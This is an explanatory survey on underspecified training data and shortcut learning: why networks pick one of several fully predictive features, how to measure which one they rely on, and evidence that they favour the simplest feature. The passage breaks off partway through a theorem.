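# Underspecified training data and out-of-distribution failure: which of several predictive features a neural network uses

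## What it means for training data to leave the choice of feature open

Training data are underspecified when they allow many models that perform equally well on similar data but behave differently elsewhere. This happens whenever several properties of the inputs each predict the right answer. A neural network can use any one or several of these properties and get the same score on the usual test of accuracy. If one property stops predicting the answer, a network that relied on it makes errors, sometimes on nearly every input, while a network that relied on something else keeps its accuracy. Researchers have found this problem in image recognition, medical diagnosis, language processing and genomics, and have described it under names including shortcut learning, spurious correlation and the Rashomon effect.

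### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The network was a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Each training picture had a label giving the right answer. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The trained network had very high held-out accuracy, which is accuracy on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. When the researchers broke the link between object and corner, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because the network had learned where the objects were and ignored their shape.

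Position and shape are both features, properties computed from the input that may help predict the label. Both are fully predictive here, because each alone separates the training labels without error. Shape is the intended feature, the one the designers want the model to use. Position is a shortcut feature, which predicts the training labels but may not predict the label when the model is in use. The change from pictures with fixed corners to pictures without them is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given.

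In some data, each feature has its own channel, a separable part of the input such as a colour plane, half of an image or a sensor. An experimenter can then blank one channel without changing the other. The images of stars and moons don't have separate channels for position and shape, because the same pixels carry both.

The pictures alone do not make shape the right answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. The background is a shortcut if the goal is to classify birds by their bodies, but it is the relevant feature if the goal is to classify them by habitat. The images and labels can be identical in both cases. The network's architecture also affects which feature it uses. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network, and they note that the design of a convolutional network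 would have prevented it from using position as a shortcut.

### The empty cells

With two features of two values each, there are four kinds of picture. Training supplies two of them.

| | Star corners (top right, bottom left) | Moon corners (top left, bottom right) |
|---|---|---|
| **Star shape** | training pictures, label "star" | empty |
| **Moon shape** | empty | training pictures, label "moon" |

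A picture from an empty cell is a conflicting input, meaning that its two features point to different labels. Any rule that gives the right answer in the two filled cells has perfect training and held-out accuracy, whatever it answers in the two empty cells. There are exactly four such rules, because each empty cell has two possible answers.

| Rule | Star in a moon corner | Moon in a star corner |
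|---|---|---|
| Use shape | "star" | "moon" |
| Use position | "moon" | "star" |
| Combine: "star" only if both features point to it | "moon" | "moon" |
| Combine: "star" if either feature points to it | "star" | "star" |

The number of rules that fit the data grows quickly as more features predict the label. In the original pictures the stars are also larger than the moons, so counting white pixels works as well. Adding size to the table gives eight cells, six of them empty, and 64 rules that fit. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, generalised the table to any number of features and called the filled cells the diagonal. They argued that because the error on a dataset is the average of the errors in its cells, and errors cannot be negative, a model has zero error on the diagonal exactly when it has zero error in each diagonal cell, whatever it does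 in the other cells. Every model that classifies purely by colour therefore solves the diagonal, and so does every model that classifies purely by shape. No model can do both across the whole table, because colour and shape give different labels in some of the other cells.

A network can also add features together. It computes a logit, a raw score that it then turns into a decision. Suppose the score is *a·s* + *b·p*, where *s* is +1 for a star and −1 for a moon, and *p* encodes position in the same way. If *a* is larger than *b* and both are positive, the decision follows shape in all four cells, just as under the pure shape rule. But if the shape becomes unreadable, so that *s* is 0, position alone still gives the right answer. Two networks can therefore agree on every input where the features conflict and still differ a great deal when one feature is missing.

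### The formal definition

The standard definition comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Let *P* be the training distribution and *F* the set of predictors that the chosen type of model can express. The risk of a predictor *f* is its average loss on data from *P*:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P,

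where ℓ measures how bad the prediction f(X) is when the true label is Y. Write *F\** for the set of predictors in *F* whose risk is nearly equal and close to the lowest possible. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different members of *F\**. This does harm when those members behave differently on data that do not come from *P*, because a procedure that checks only risk on *P* has no means of picking the right one. In the example of stars and moons, all four rules belong to *F\**.

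The definition also applies to models other than classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 days gives 0.3 a day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10 days. In their simulation, two pairs of values that fitted the early data identically gave forecasts of peak infections that differed by orders of magnitude.

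A related literature calls *F\** the Rashomon set, meaning all models whose loss lies within a chosen tolerance of the best one. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, distinguish the size of this set from how often its members make different predictions for the same input and how often they make the same prediction using different features. They trained pools of 100 networks and found that larger sets did not necessarily show more of either kind of difference. The number of good models is therefore a poor measure of the danger, which depends on whether those models use different features.

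Underspecification is defined by what a whole training procedure could return, so retraining may not reveal it. D'Amour and colleagues retrained models while changing only small things such as the random seed, then looked for variation on stress tests, which are evaluations built to reveal behaviour that held-out accuracy does not measure. Such variation is good evidence of underspecification, but its absence is little evidence against it. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks from ten random starting points on data that left the choice of feature entirely open, and the networks' order of preference among the features barely changed. A hundred retrained networks could all use position, and so agree with one another, even though the user wanted them to use shape.

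### Why more of the same data does not help

If a cell has probability zero under the training distribution, the training set will contain no examples from it, however large the set is. The held-out set comes from the same distribution, so it has none either. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for curves. It considers two target functions that agree on every input from 0 to some limit *a*, and whose slopes differ by Δr beyond a later point *K*. Examples from the range 0 to *a* are the same for both targets, so a deterministic learner returns the same function for both. At an input *x* beyond *K*, the targets are |Δr|(*x* − *K*) apart, so a single prediction must miss at least one of them by at least half that distance. The bound holds for any learning method and any number of examples.

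On a conflicting input, shape and position require opposite answers. A network's accuracy judged by shape and its accuracy judged by position therefore add up to 100% on those inputs, so adding training pictures from the filled cells of the table of stars and moons cannot raise both.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran the experiment, training networks to give the day of the week for dates from 1900 to 2099 and testing them on other centuries. Accuracy on those centuries was between 6.7% and 15.4%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Changing the input format, which gave each century digit its own input unit and so left some units inactive throughout training, did not help. When the networks received the century as a single number, which does vary in training, accuracy fell to between 0.6% and 2.9%.

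*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a trained network as if it had minimised L + N·D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the model's predictions are imperfect. A shortcut that is sometimes wrong has a larger D than a reliable feature, so with enough examples the extra bits for its errors outnumber the bits saved by its simplicity. But if both features are fully predictive, D is zero for both, and on this account the network uses the simpler feature however much data there is.

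In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the quantity of data separately from the range of concepts and the share of combinations covered. Success on new combinations depended on the diversity of the data, and more data alone did not produce it. They also prove that a network can generalise perfectly from few combinations if its internal representation is a sum of separate components, one for each concept, and they found that wider coverage pushes networks towards this structure.

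### Two failures with different causes

A network may rely on a shortcut because the shortcut improves its predictions on the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the ink carried information about the label that the lesion's appearance lacked. A predictor must use the ink to reach the best possible held-out accuracy, but the ink will be missing when the classifier helps make the diagnosis.

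Underspecification is a different fault. The intended feature is enough for the best possible prediction, but nothing in the data favours it over the shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, distinguish the two cases by whether the shortcut still carries information about the label once the intended feature is known. The ink does, but position in the pictures of stars and moons does not, because the shape already determines the label.

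In a common intermediate case, the intended feature always predicts the correct label and the shortcut usually does. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes it as one of the most canonical settings in this research.

| Situation in the training data | Best predictor for held-out accuracy | Effect of more data of the same kind |
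|---|---|---|
| Structural conflict: the shortcut adds information | uses both features | favours the shortcut more strongly |
| Intended feature always right, shortcut sometimes wrong | uses the intended feature | adds examples that contradict the shortcut |
| Both features always right | uses either, or both | none |

Training can go wrong even in the intermediate case. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples in which one input gave the label exactly and another, the shortcut, was ten times larger in scale and matched the label 90% of the time. The model fitted every training example, but on new examples it scored about 90% where the shortcut was right and about 30% where it was wrong. On held-out data with the original mix, the weighted average is 84%, well below the 100% that the exact feature allows. Held-out accuracy would therefore have revealed the problem, which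 it could not do if both features were fully predictive.

Under structural conflict, removing the shortcut lowers held-out accuracy. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, predicted how often one optimisation algorithm beats another on a numerical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they sample, so stretching the scale while keeping the order does not affect them. A model with access to all features explained 85% of the variance on ordinary test problems and 23% on stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot alter explained 45% on both, so making the model robust reduced its score on ordinary problems by nearly half. D'Amour and colleagues point out that robustness need not lower the score under pure underspecification, because a predictor that uses the intended feature is already among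 the best.

Current work still conflates the two. Tanaka and colleagues define a spurious feature as one that carries information the core feature lacks during training. By that definition, position would not count as spurious in the pictures of stars and moons, even though it caused the failure. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* takes a better approach by allowing a spurious correlation to be perfect.

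### Terms for comparing features

When two features predict the label equally well, the data cannot explain why a network uses one rather than the other. But networks and training methods are strongly biased toward some features, and describing these biases takes four terms. *Shortcuts*, a popular account by Geirhos and two co-authors published in The Gradient in 2020, concluded that there was no reason to expect a preference, which is true only of the data alone.

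- **Predictivity** is the share of examples on which a feature alone gives the right label.
- **Availability**, a term from Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, is how easily a network can extract and use a feature, apart from its predictivity.
- **Reliance** is how far a model's predictions depend on a given feature.
- **Simplicity bias** is the tendency of trained networks to fit the labels with the simplest function or feature that suffices.

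Some reliance on a shortcut can be correct, so Hermann and colleagues measure bias as the network's reliance minus that of the statistically best classifier. Simplicity is the least settled of these ideas, and Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, finds no consensus on how to define it. Some researchers count the straight pieces in a decision boundary, others count the parameters a model needs to learn the feature, and others measure the length of the feature's shortest description. Paren expects these measures to agree on most real data.

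### What one needs to know about a trained network

The first step is to establish which feature the network uses. Inputs from the empty cells can show this, as can inputs with one channel blanked or replaced.

How much accuracy a network loses depends on how position fails as a predictor. If position and shape indicate different labels on a share *q* of the inputs in use, and shape gives the correct label, a network that follows position alone is right on 1 − *q* of all inputs. That is 50% if position has become random and zero if its relation to the label has reversed. A network that has also learned shape may lose much less accuracy.

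Designers can add examples to the empty cells, change the training so that the network learns more than one feature, or train several networks and use a stress test to choose among them. In a structural conflict, they must also decide how much held-out accuracy to give up.

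## How to measure which feature a network uses

A reliance test changes one feature of the input, leaves the others alone and records how the network's predictions change. If each feature has its own channel, an experimenter can overwrite that channel at test time, with no further training. The replacement value matters a great deal. For the same network, one replacement can reduce accuracy to the level of guessing while another leaves it at 100%, so it takes several tests to establish how the network combines its features. A sensible order is:

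1. Train a separate network on each channel alone and record its held-out accuracy.
2. Take the full network, trained on all the channels, and set one channel to zero on every test input.
3. Fill that channel with its mean over the training data instead.
4. Shuffle the channel, so that each test input receives the contents of a randomly chosen example.
5. Put the channel in conflict with the others, by giving each input the contents of an example from a different class.

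Steps 2 to 5 are then repeated for each of the other channels.

### What each channel could deliver

If a network trained on all channels performs at chance when only channel B carries information, it may have ignored B during training, or B may contain nothing that this kind of network can learn. Training a second network with the same architecture on B alone, for long enough, shows which explanation is right.

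Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, planted two cues in black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels. One cue was a pattern of 27 pixels, spread evenly across the image in class I, near the centre in class II and in the corners in class III. The other was three small symbols, also 27 pixels in total, at random positions: one plus and two crosses for class I, two pluses and one cross for class II, and three pluses for class III. Either cue was enough to classify the images, since a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons reached 99.25% accuracy when trained on the pattern alone and 100% on the symbols alone. But training took an average of 849 passes through the data for the symbols and 95 for the pattern, so an experimenter who stopped after 100 passes might have wrongly concluded that the network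 could not learn the symbols.

A single-channel baseline measures how well a feature predicts the label, not whether an existing network uses it. Some methods of measuring a feature's importance don't test the existing network either, because they remove the feature, retrain the model and record the loss of accuracy. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) recommends this for correlated features. It fails when two features are both fully predictive. A network retrained without one of them still scores 100% using the other, so the method gives both an importance of zero, even if the original network relied entirely on one.

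### Overwriting one channel of the full network

**Zeroing** a channel shows what the network does when that channel is stuck at zero, so it is the right test if a broken sensor will output zeros. Zero may still favour one class over others, depending on how the engineers encoded the data.

**Mean-filling** replaces a feature with its training mean, which is meant to be a neutral value. Many engineers standardise their inputs by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and *Knockout* (2024) points out that the mean is then zero. The mean can still be a strange input, since the average of thousands of photographs is a grey blur that resembles none of them.

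**Shuffling** uses only real contents, but it can pair them with the wrong partners. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, which are models that average many decision trees. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define the resulting score formally. Let *S* be the set of input coordinates in the channel, and *R* the remaining coordinates. Draw an example (*x*, *y*) from the data distribution, then draw a second example *x′* independently and keep only its *S* part. The *S*-randomised accuracy of a classifier *f* is

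Acc_S(f) = E[1{f(x′_S, x_R) = y}],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. For two equally common classes, Shah and colleagues conclude that a network relies exclusively on *S* if randomising *S* brings accuracy down to 50% and randomising *R* leaves it unchanged. They add two further conditions, on the ranking and the distribution of the logits, which turn out to matter in the example below. They applied these measures to synthetic data and to images that stack a handwritten digit on a photograph.

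**Conflicting inputs** show which feature a network uses when two features indicate different classes. If there are more than two classes, the experimenter needs two measures. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) defines them for images that combine an object from one class with a texture from another. Conflict accuracy is the share of these images that the network assigns to the object's class, and the texture-choice rate is the share it assigns to the texture's class. Both can be low, because the network may choose a third class.

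Shuffling and conflict are closely related. With *K* equally common classes, a randomly chosen donor comes from the right class once in *K* times. So if the channels vary independently within each class,

Acc_S = (1/K) × (ordinary accuracy) + (1 − 1/K) × (conflict accuracy).

With two classes, half of the shuffled inputs contain no conflict at all.

### A worked example

Suppose a network takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, and computes the logit 6*a* + 2*b* − 4. It predicts class 1 if the logit is positive and class 0 if it is negative. In the data, both inputs are 1 for every example of class 1 and 0 for every example of class 0, and the classes are equally common.

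| Change to the input | Logit for class 1 | Logit for class 0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −4 | 100% |
| *a* set to 0 | −2 | −4 | 50% |
| *a* set to its mean, 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| *a* shuffled | 4 or −2 | −4 or 2 | 50% |
| *b* set to 0 | 2 | −4 | 100% |
| *b* set to its mean, 0.5 | 3 | −3 | 100% |
| *b* shuffled | 4 or 2 | −4 or −2 | 100% |

The features *a* and *b* conflict on two inputs. The logit is 2 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and −2 when *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so the network follows *a* on both.

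Zeroing *a* and filling it with its mean give different results because zero is the value *a* takes in class 0. Setting *a* to zero changes nothing for class 0, but it turns every class 1 input into a conflicting input, which the network gets wrong. Shuffling *a* has the same effect on half of the inputs in each class. The mean, 0.5, favours neither class, so the network's output depends on *b*, which always indicates the correct class.

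Whether zeroing the first feature halves this network's accuracy or does no harm depends only on whether the feature's two values are coded as 0 and 1 or as −1 and +1. Let *s* = 2*a* − 1 and *p* = 2*b* − 1, so that both features take the values −1 and +1. The logit becomes 3*s* + *p*, and zero is now the midpoint of each feature's values. Setting *s* to zero leaves accuracy at 100%, although the network and the data are the same as before.

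The network has learned both features and gives *a* three times the weight of *b*. A researcher who only zeroed *a* would miss that the network had learned *b*, and one who only replaced *a* with its mean would think that *a* hardly mattered.

The mean is not always neutral either. If class 1 makes up 80% of the data, the mean of *a* is 0.8. Filling *a* with 0.8 gives class 0 a logit of 0.8, so the network assigns every input to class 1 and gets 80% accuracy. Filling *a* with its mean gives 100% accuracy in this example only if class 1 makes up between one third and two thirds of the data.

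Accuracy can also stay the same when a feature that the network uses is shuffled. Shuffling *b* leaves accuracy at 100% but changes some logits from 4 to 2 and others from −4 to −2. Shah and colleagues therefore call a network invariant to a feature only if the logits stay essentially the same.

They also use the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of class 1 predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of class 1 inputs that the model classifies as class 1. The curve plots precision against recall as the decision threshold varies, so the area under it depends only on how the logits rank the inputs. With *a* shuffled, the area is about 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a network that uses *a* alone. The difference shows the contribution of *b*, even though both networks have 50% accuracy. With *a* set to zero, the area is 1 because every class 1 input still ranks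 above every class 0 input.

### Removing a planted cue

When Wolnitza and Dellen trained their network on images containing both cues, it scored 97.46% on new images of the same kind. It scored 96.17% on images with only the pattern and 33.26% on images with only the symbols, which is chance level for three classes. The baseline of 100% shows that the symbols were learnable. Networks with ten hidden layers gave almost the same results.

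The 33% should be interpreted cautiously because the symbol-only images are unfamiliar to the network. They have about half as many lit pixels as the training images, and those pixels lie at random positions, much like the class I pattern. A network that responds only to pixel positions might put every such image in class I and be right exactly a third of the time. The single-cue networks show that unfamiliar images can lower accuracy even when the cue a network was trained on is still present. The network trained on the pattern alone fell from 99.25% to 79.18% when symbols were added to the images, and the network trained on the symbols alone fell from 100% to 67.93% when the pattern was added.

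Wolnitza and Dellen also ran a test that keeps both cues in the image. They gave 23% of the test images a pattern from the wrong class, and the network trained on both cues scored 75.61%. If it was right on 97.46% of the other images, those account for 75.0 points, so its accuracy on the conflicting images was between 2% and 3%. The network therefore followed the pattern almost every time the cues conflicted. This is stronger evidence than the 33%, although the symbols could still have had a small weight, like *b* in the worked example.

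The same tests can detect a network that uses both cues. Wolnitza and Dellen trained another network of the same size on data in which 23% of the patterns were wrong. It scored 85.01% on the symbols alone and 77.38% on the pattern alone. A deeper network, with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, scored 32.99% and 93.36%, so it again relied mainly on the pattern, even though the symbols would have given it perfect accuracy.

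*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced shiftMNIST, which adds planted cues to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the left edge of the image revealed the digit. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture. At test time, the researchers removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random.

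| Network | Training error, pixel | Error without the pixel | Training error, texture | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, a standard image network | 0.00% | 73.80% | 0.00% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network | 0.00% | 57.09% | 0.18% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network with an extra loss term | 0.02% | 34.73% | 0.53% | 59.99% |

The digits were easy to learn, as the invertible network had a test error of only 0.39% after training on ordinary MNIST. Yet after training with the planted pixel, the ResNet misclassified nearly three quarters of the images when only that pixel was missing. The extra loss term reduced the errors on the changed images. It penalises the network for leaving information about the label in the part of its representation that the classifier does not use.

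The ResNet's two error rates don't show that it relied more on texture than on the pixel, because removing the pixel only takes a cue away, while a random texture usually points to a wrong answer. If one random texture in ten happens to be right, a network that follows texture alone has an error of 90%. The ResNet's error was 87.83%, so it gave the digit's true class on only about 2% of the images with a conflicting texture. It was right on 26% of images when the pixel was removed.

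### Fourteen coupled sensors

Real channels often depend on one another. In *Lightweight CNN-Based Anomaly Detection for High Voltage Converter Modulators*, Cencillo, Concepción and colleagues (2026) studied the power supplies of the Spallation Neutron Source, a particle accelerator at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Fourteen sensors record each high-voltage pulse at successive stages of the same circuit. A network must predict from one pulse whether the next will be faulty. The researchers compared four convolutional network designs that differ in when they combine the sensors' signals and when they filter each signal over time. They trained each design 15 times on each of the accelerator's four subsystems.

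They then set one sensor at a time to zero, which was its mean because they had standardised the data. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve rather than by accuracy, because faults make up only 15% to 21% of the pulses and a model that always predicts "normal" is right 79% to 85% of the time. Before they set any sensor to zero, the average area for each of the four designs was between 0.773 and 0.816.

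| Sensor set to zero | Standard convolution | Filter, then combine | Combine, then filter | Combine, reweight, then filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer flux, phase C | −0.275 | −0.217 | −0.240 | −0.246 |
| Output voltage | −0.209 | −0.164 | −0.177 | −0.181 |
| Capacitor-bank current | −0.241 | −0.211 | −0.283 | −0.168 |
| Largest drop among the other eleven | −0.083 | −0.083 | −0.056 | −0.067 |

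How well a sensor separates the classes by itself is a poor guide to how much a trained network relies on it. The output voltage was the most broadly informative single sensor. Its average level differed between normal and pre-fault pulses for every type of fault, whereas the phase C flux showed no clear difference for faults in the power switches. But zeroing the flux sensor hurt performance more than zeroing the voltage sensor in all four designs. Flux was the most important sensor in three designs, and capacitor-bank current was the most important in the fourth.

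Cencillo and colleagues suggest that the flux sensor carries some of the same information as the voltage sensor, so a network can compensate when the voltage is missing. This is plausible because the two signals are strongly correlated in every subsystem. Zeroing both at once would test the explanation. If the network can use either signal in place of the other, performance should drop by more than the sum of the drops from zeroing each one alone.

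When the researchers zeroed whole groups of related sensors, the score mostly fell by less than the sum of the drops from zeroing each sensor alone. In the standard design, zeroing the voltage and current sensors at the output and the capacitor bank together reduced the score by 0.346, while the four separate drops add up to 0.492. The score could have fallen further, since random ranking would give about 0.15 to 0.21. The network may compare these sensors with one another, so that losing any of them spoils the comparison. Alternatively, one flat signal among live ones may be a more unusual input than a whole group of flat signals. In either case, the drop for a single sensor overstates the information that only this sensor provides.

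### Errors and the direction in which they push

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate of reliance | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The blank or mismatched channel is an unfamiliar input | usually too high | compare several replacement values |
| A correlated channel stands in for the missing one | too low | overwrite both channels together |
| A bias term pushes all predictions into one class | too high or too low, depending on how common that class is | count the predictions per class and use a ranking score |
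| Average accuracy hides the direction of the errors | no fixed direction | report the error rate for each class |

**Unfamiliar inputs.** Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, tested a ResNet on photographs with small square patches blacked out. Its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had nothing to do with the photograph. The network often changed its answer even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first, so the loss of information cannot be the main cause. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that grey patches did less harm than black ones. They also found that blacking out random patches reduced accuracy more than blacking out the most relevant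 regions first, because scattered squares look like a crossword.

Some architectures make it possible to remove parts of an input more cleanly. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of separate patches, and Jain and colleagues left patches out, which kept the predictions spread across the classes. Blanking out parts of the input during training is another solution, but it produces a different network from the one being studied.

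Shuffling has a similar problem. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a medical dataset that records sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column creates pregnant men, and the model has no data on which to base predictions for them. In a simulation with ten features, they gave two a correlation of 0.9. For neural networks and random forests, shuffling ranked those two above three others that had the same effect on the outcome. For linear models, it ranked them correctly.

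*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes restricting the shuffling so that the new inputs stay close to the original data. This is good for estimating how much a feature contributes on ordinary data, but it can't show which of two fully predictive features a network uses. In the worked example, every input with *b* = 1 also has *a* = 1, so a shuffle that allows only combinations found in the data changes nothing and gives *a* an importance of zero. The experimenter wants to know how the network behaves on the missing combinations, which are the empty cells in the table of stars and moons.

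**Bias terms.** A bias term is a constant that the network adds to a score, such as the −4 in the worked example. When a channel is blank, the bias term can decide the prediction and push it towards one class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show this kind of drift in a classifier of brain scans. When they blacked out parts of a scan away from the tumour, the network changed its prediction from "tumour" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. To measure the drift, they compare how often the network predicts each class before and after blanking, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

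The correction leaves the network unchanged and fits a linear adjustment to its logits, so that predictions on blanked inputs match the original predictions as closely as possible. In the worked example, zeroing *a* gives logits of −2 and −4, and adding 3 to both restores accuracy to 100% because the logits still contain the information from *b*. However, the corrected score describes only the network with the adjustment. Without it, the network will still make errors if the sensor for *a* fails.

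The direction of this error depends on the test set. Zeroing *a* makes the example network predict class 0 for every input, so its accuracy equals the share of class 0 in the test set. The network would seem to rely little on *a* if that share were 80%, but heavily if it were 20%.

Zeroing *a* and shuffling *a* both gave 50% accuracy, which hides a difference in the direction of the errors. If class 1 means "faulty", zeroing makes the network miss every fault and raise no false alarms, while shuffling makes it miss half of the faults and raise false alarms on half of the normal inputs. An operator would need to respond quite differently to these two failures.

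### Features that share the same pixels

Researchers cannot fully separate shape from texture in a photograph, so they weaken one while trying to preserve the other. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) smoothed away texture with a filter, and disrupted local shape by shuffling the tiles of a six-by-six grid. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was removed and 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Earlier tests, which used images whose shape and texture indicated different classes, had found that the networks follow texture. These findings could both be true, because the feature a network follows when the two conflict may not be the one whose loss lowers its accuracy most.

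The comparison has another weakness. Rearranging the tiles may simply destroy more information than smoothing does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, therefore measured the damage separately. They described each image by a fixed set of handcrafted features and calculated *J*, the spread between the classes divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

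1 − J(altered images) / J(original images),

which is zero if the alteration leaves the classes as distinct as before. They then compared blurring, which removes texture, with a smooth warping of the image, which disrupts shape, at similar values of the index. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blurring, which points to texture and reverses the conclusion drawn from unmatched alterations. The result still depends on the choice of alterations and on the handcrafted features behind the index. With separate channels the problem is smaller, because an experimenter can remove each channel completely and use the single-channel baselines to check that both were equally informative.

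Tests with conflicting images have further problems when the features share pixels. The best-known benchmark, from 2019, combines the shape of one object with the texture of another and reports shape answers as a share of all shape and texture answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%, although the first hardly recognises either feature. The benchmark also considers only a small subset of the classes the networks can predict. When Kim and colleagues allowed all the classes, convolutional networks gave the shape's class for 4% of the images on average and the texture's class for 21%, compared with 20% and 30% for the subset. Restricting the classes therefore raises the share of shape answers from 16% to 40% for the same networks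 and images. Reporting the shape and texture rates separately, over all the classes, avoids both problems.

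## Predicting the choice: networks prefer the simplest feature

When several features are fully predictive, a neural network usually relies on the simplest one, often exclusively. If we can tell which feature is simplest for a network, we can therefore predict its choice before training it. Two papers from 2020 established this pattern with different data and different ideas of simplicity. Both found that a network can rely on a simple feature even when a more complex one is more reliable.

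### Lines and slabs

Shah and colleagues built data in which every feature separates two classes perfectly, but some features need a more complicated boundary than others. Each input is a list of numbers, usually 50, and each number is one feature. For a linear feature, the negative examples lie between −1 and −0.1 and the positive examples between 0.1 and 1, so a single cut at zero separates them. For a slab feature, the classes occupy alternating strips of the number line. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature alone.

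| Feature | Position of the classes | Linear pieces needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | one class on each side of zero | 1 |
| 3-slab | one class in the middle, the other on both sides | 2 |
| 5-slab | five alternating strips | 4 |
| 7-slab | seven alternating strips | 6 |

One dataset combined a linear feature with 49 five-slab features, and another combined a five-slab feature with 49 seven-slab features. The researchers randomly rotated the data so that no single network input corresponded to one feature. They trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, then shuffled either the simplest feature or all the others. The results below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 0.5 means chance.

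| Training data | Simplest feature shuffled | All other features shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| One linear feature, 49 five-slab features | 0.49 to 0.51 | 1.00 |
| One five-slab feature, 49 seven-slab features | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Shuffling the simplest feature reduced the area under the curve to chance, so the complex features contributed almost nothing. Shuffling all 49 complex features left the logits essentially unchanged. A monitor that uses the network's outputs to detect unusual data would therefore miss the change.

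A network with 2,000 hidden units relied exclusively on one linear feature even when the data also contained 249 complex ones. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the cause was not a shortage of data or capacity.

The result also held for four activation functions (the functions that units apply to their summed inputs) and three optimisers. It did not change with dropout (which switches off random units during training), weight decay (which penalises large weights), or initial weights between a tenth of the usual size and ten times that size. The only change that helped was starting from a network that already used slabs. Shah and colleagues trained a network on slab features alone, then continued training on data that included a linear feature, and the network ended up using both kinds of feature.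 When they started halfway between those weights and random ones, the network used only the linear feature.

### Digits stacked on vehicles

Shah and colleagues tested the same idea on images by placing a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. One class paired the digit zero with cars and the other paired the digit one with trucks, so either half of the image indicated the label. Four standard convolutional networks classified these images almost perfectly. Shuffling the digits reduced the area under the precision-recall curve to between 0.50 and 0.52, while shuffling the vehicles left it at 1.00. Two other pairings of digits and photographs gave the same result.

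One of the four networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle half alone, so the vehicles were learnable. But they were slightly less predictive in practice than the digits, even though a photograph of a car in principle always identifies its class. This experiment therefore doesn't fully separate simplicity from predictivity. The slab data do, because networks can learn the slab features perfectly.

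### The theorem

Shah and colleagues proved that the bias occurs in a small model. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has *d* coordinates:

- *x*₁ = *y*, which is the linear feature.
- *x*₂ is 0 if *y* = −1, and is +1 or −1 at random if *y* = +1, which makes it a 3-slab feature.
- The other *d* − 2 coordinates are random noise.

The network has one hidden layer of *k* units. Each unit is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network computes

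f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ · x),

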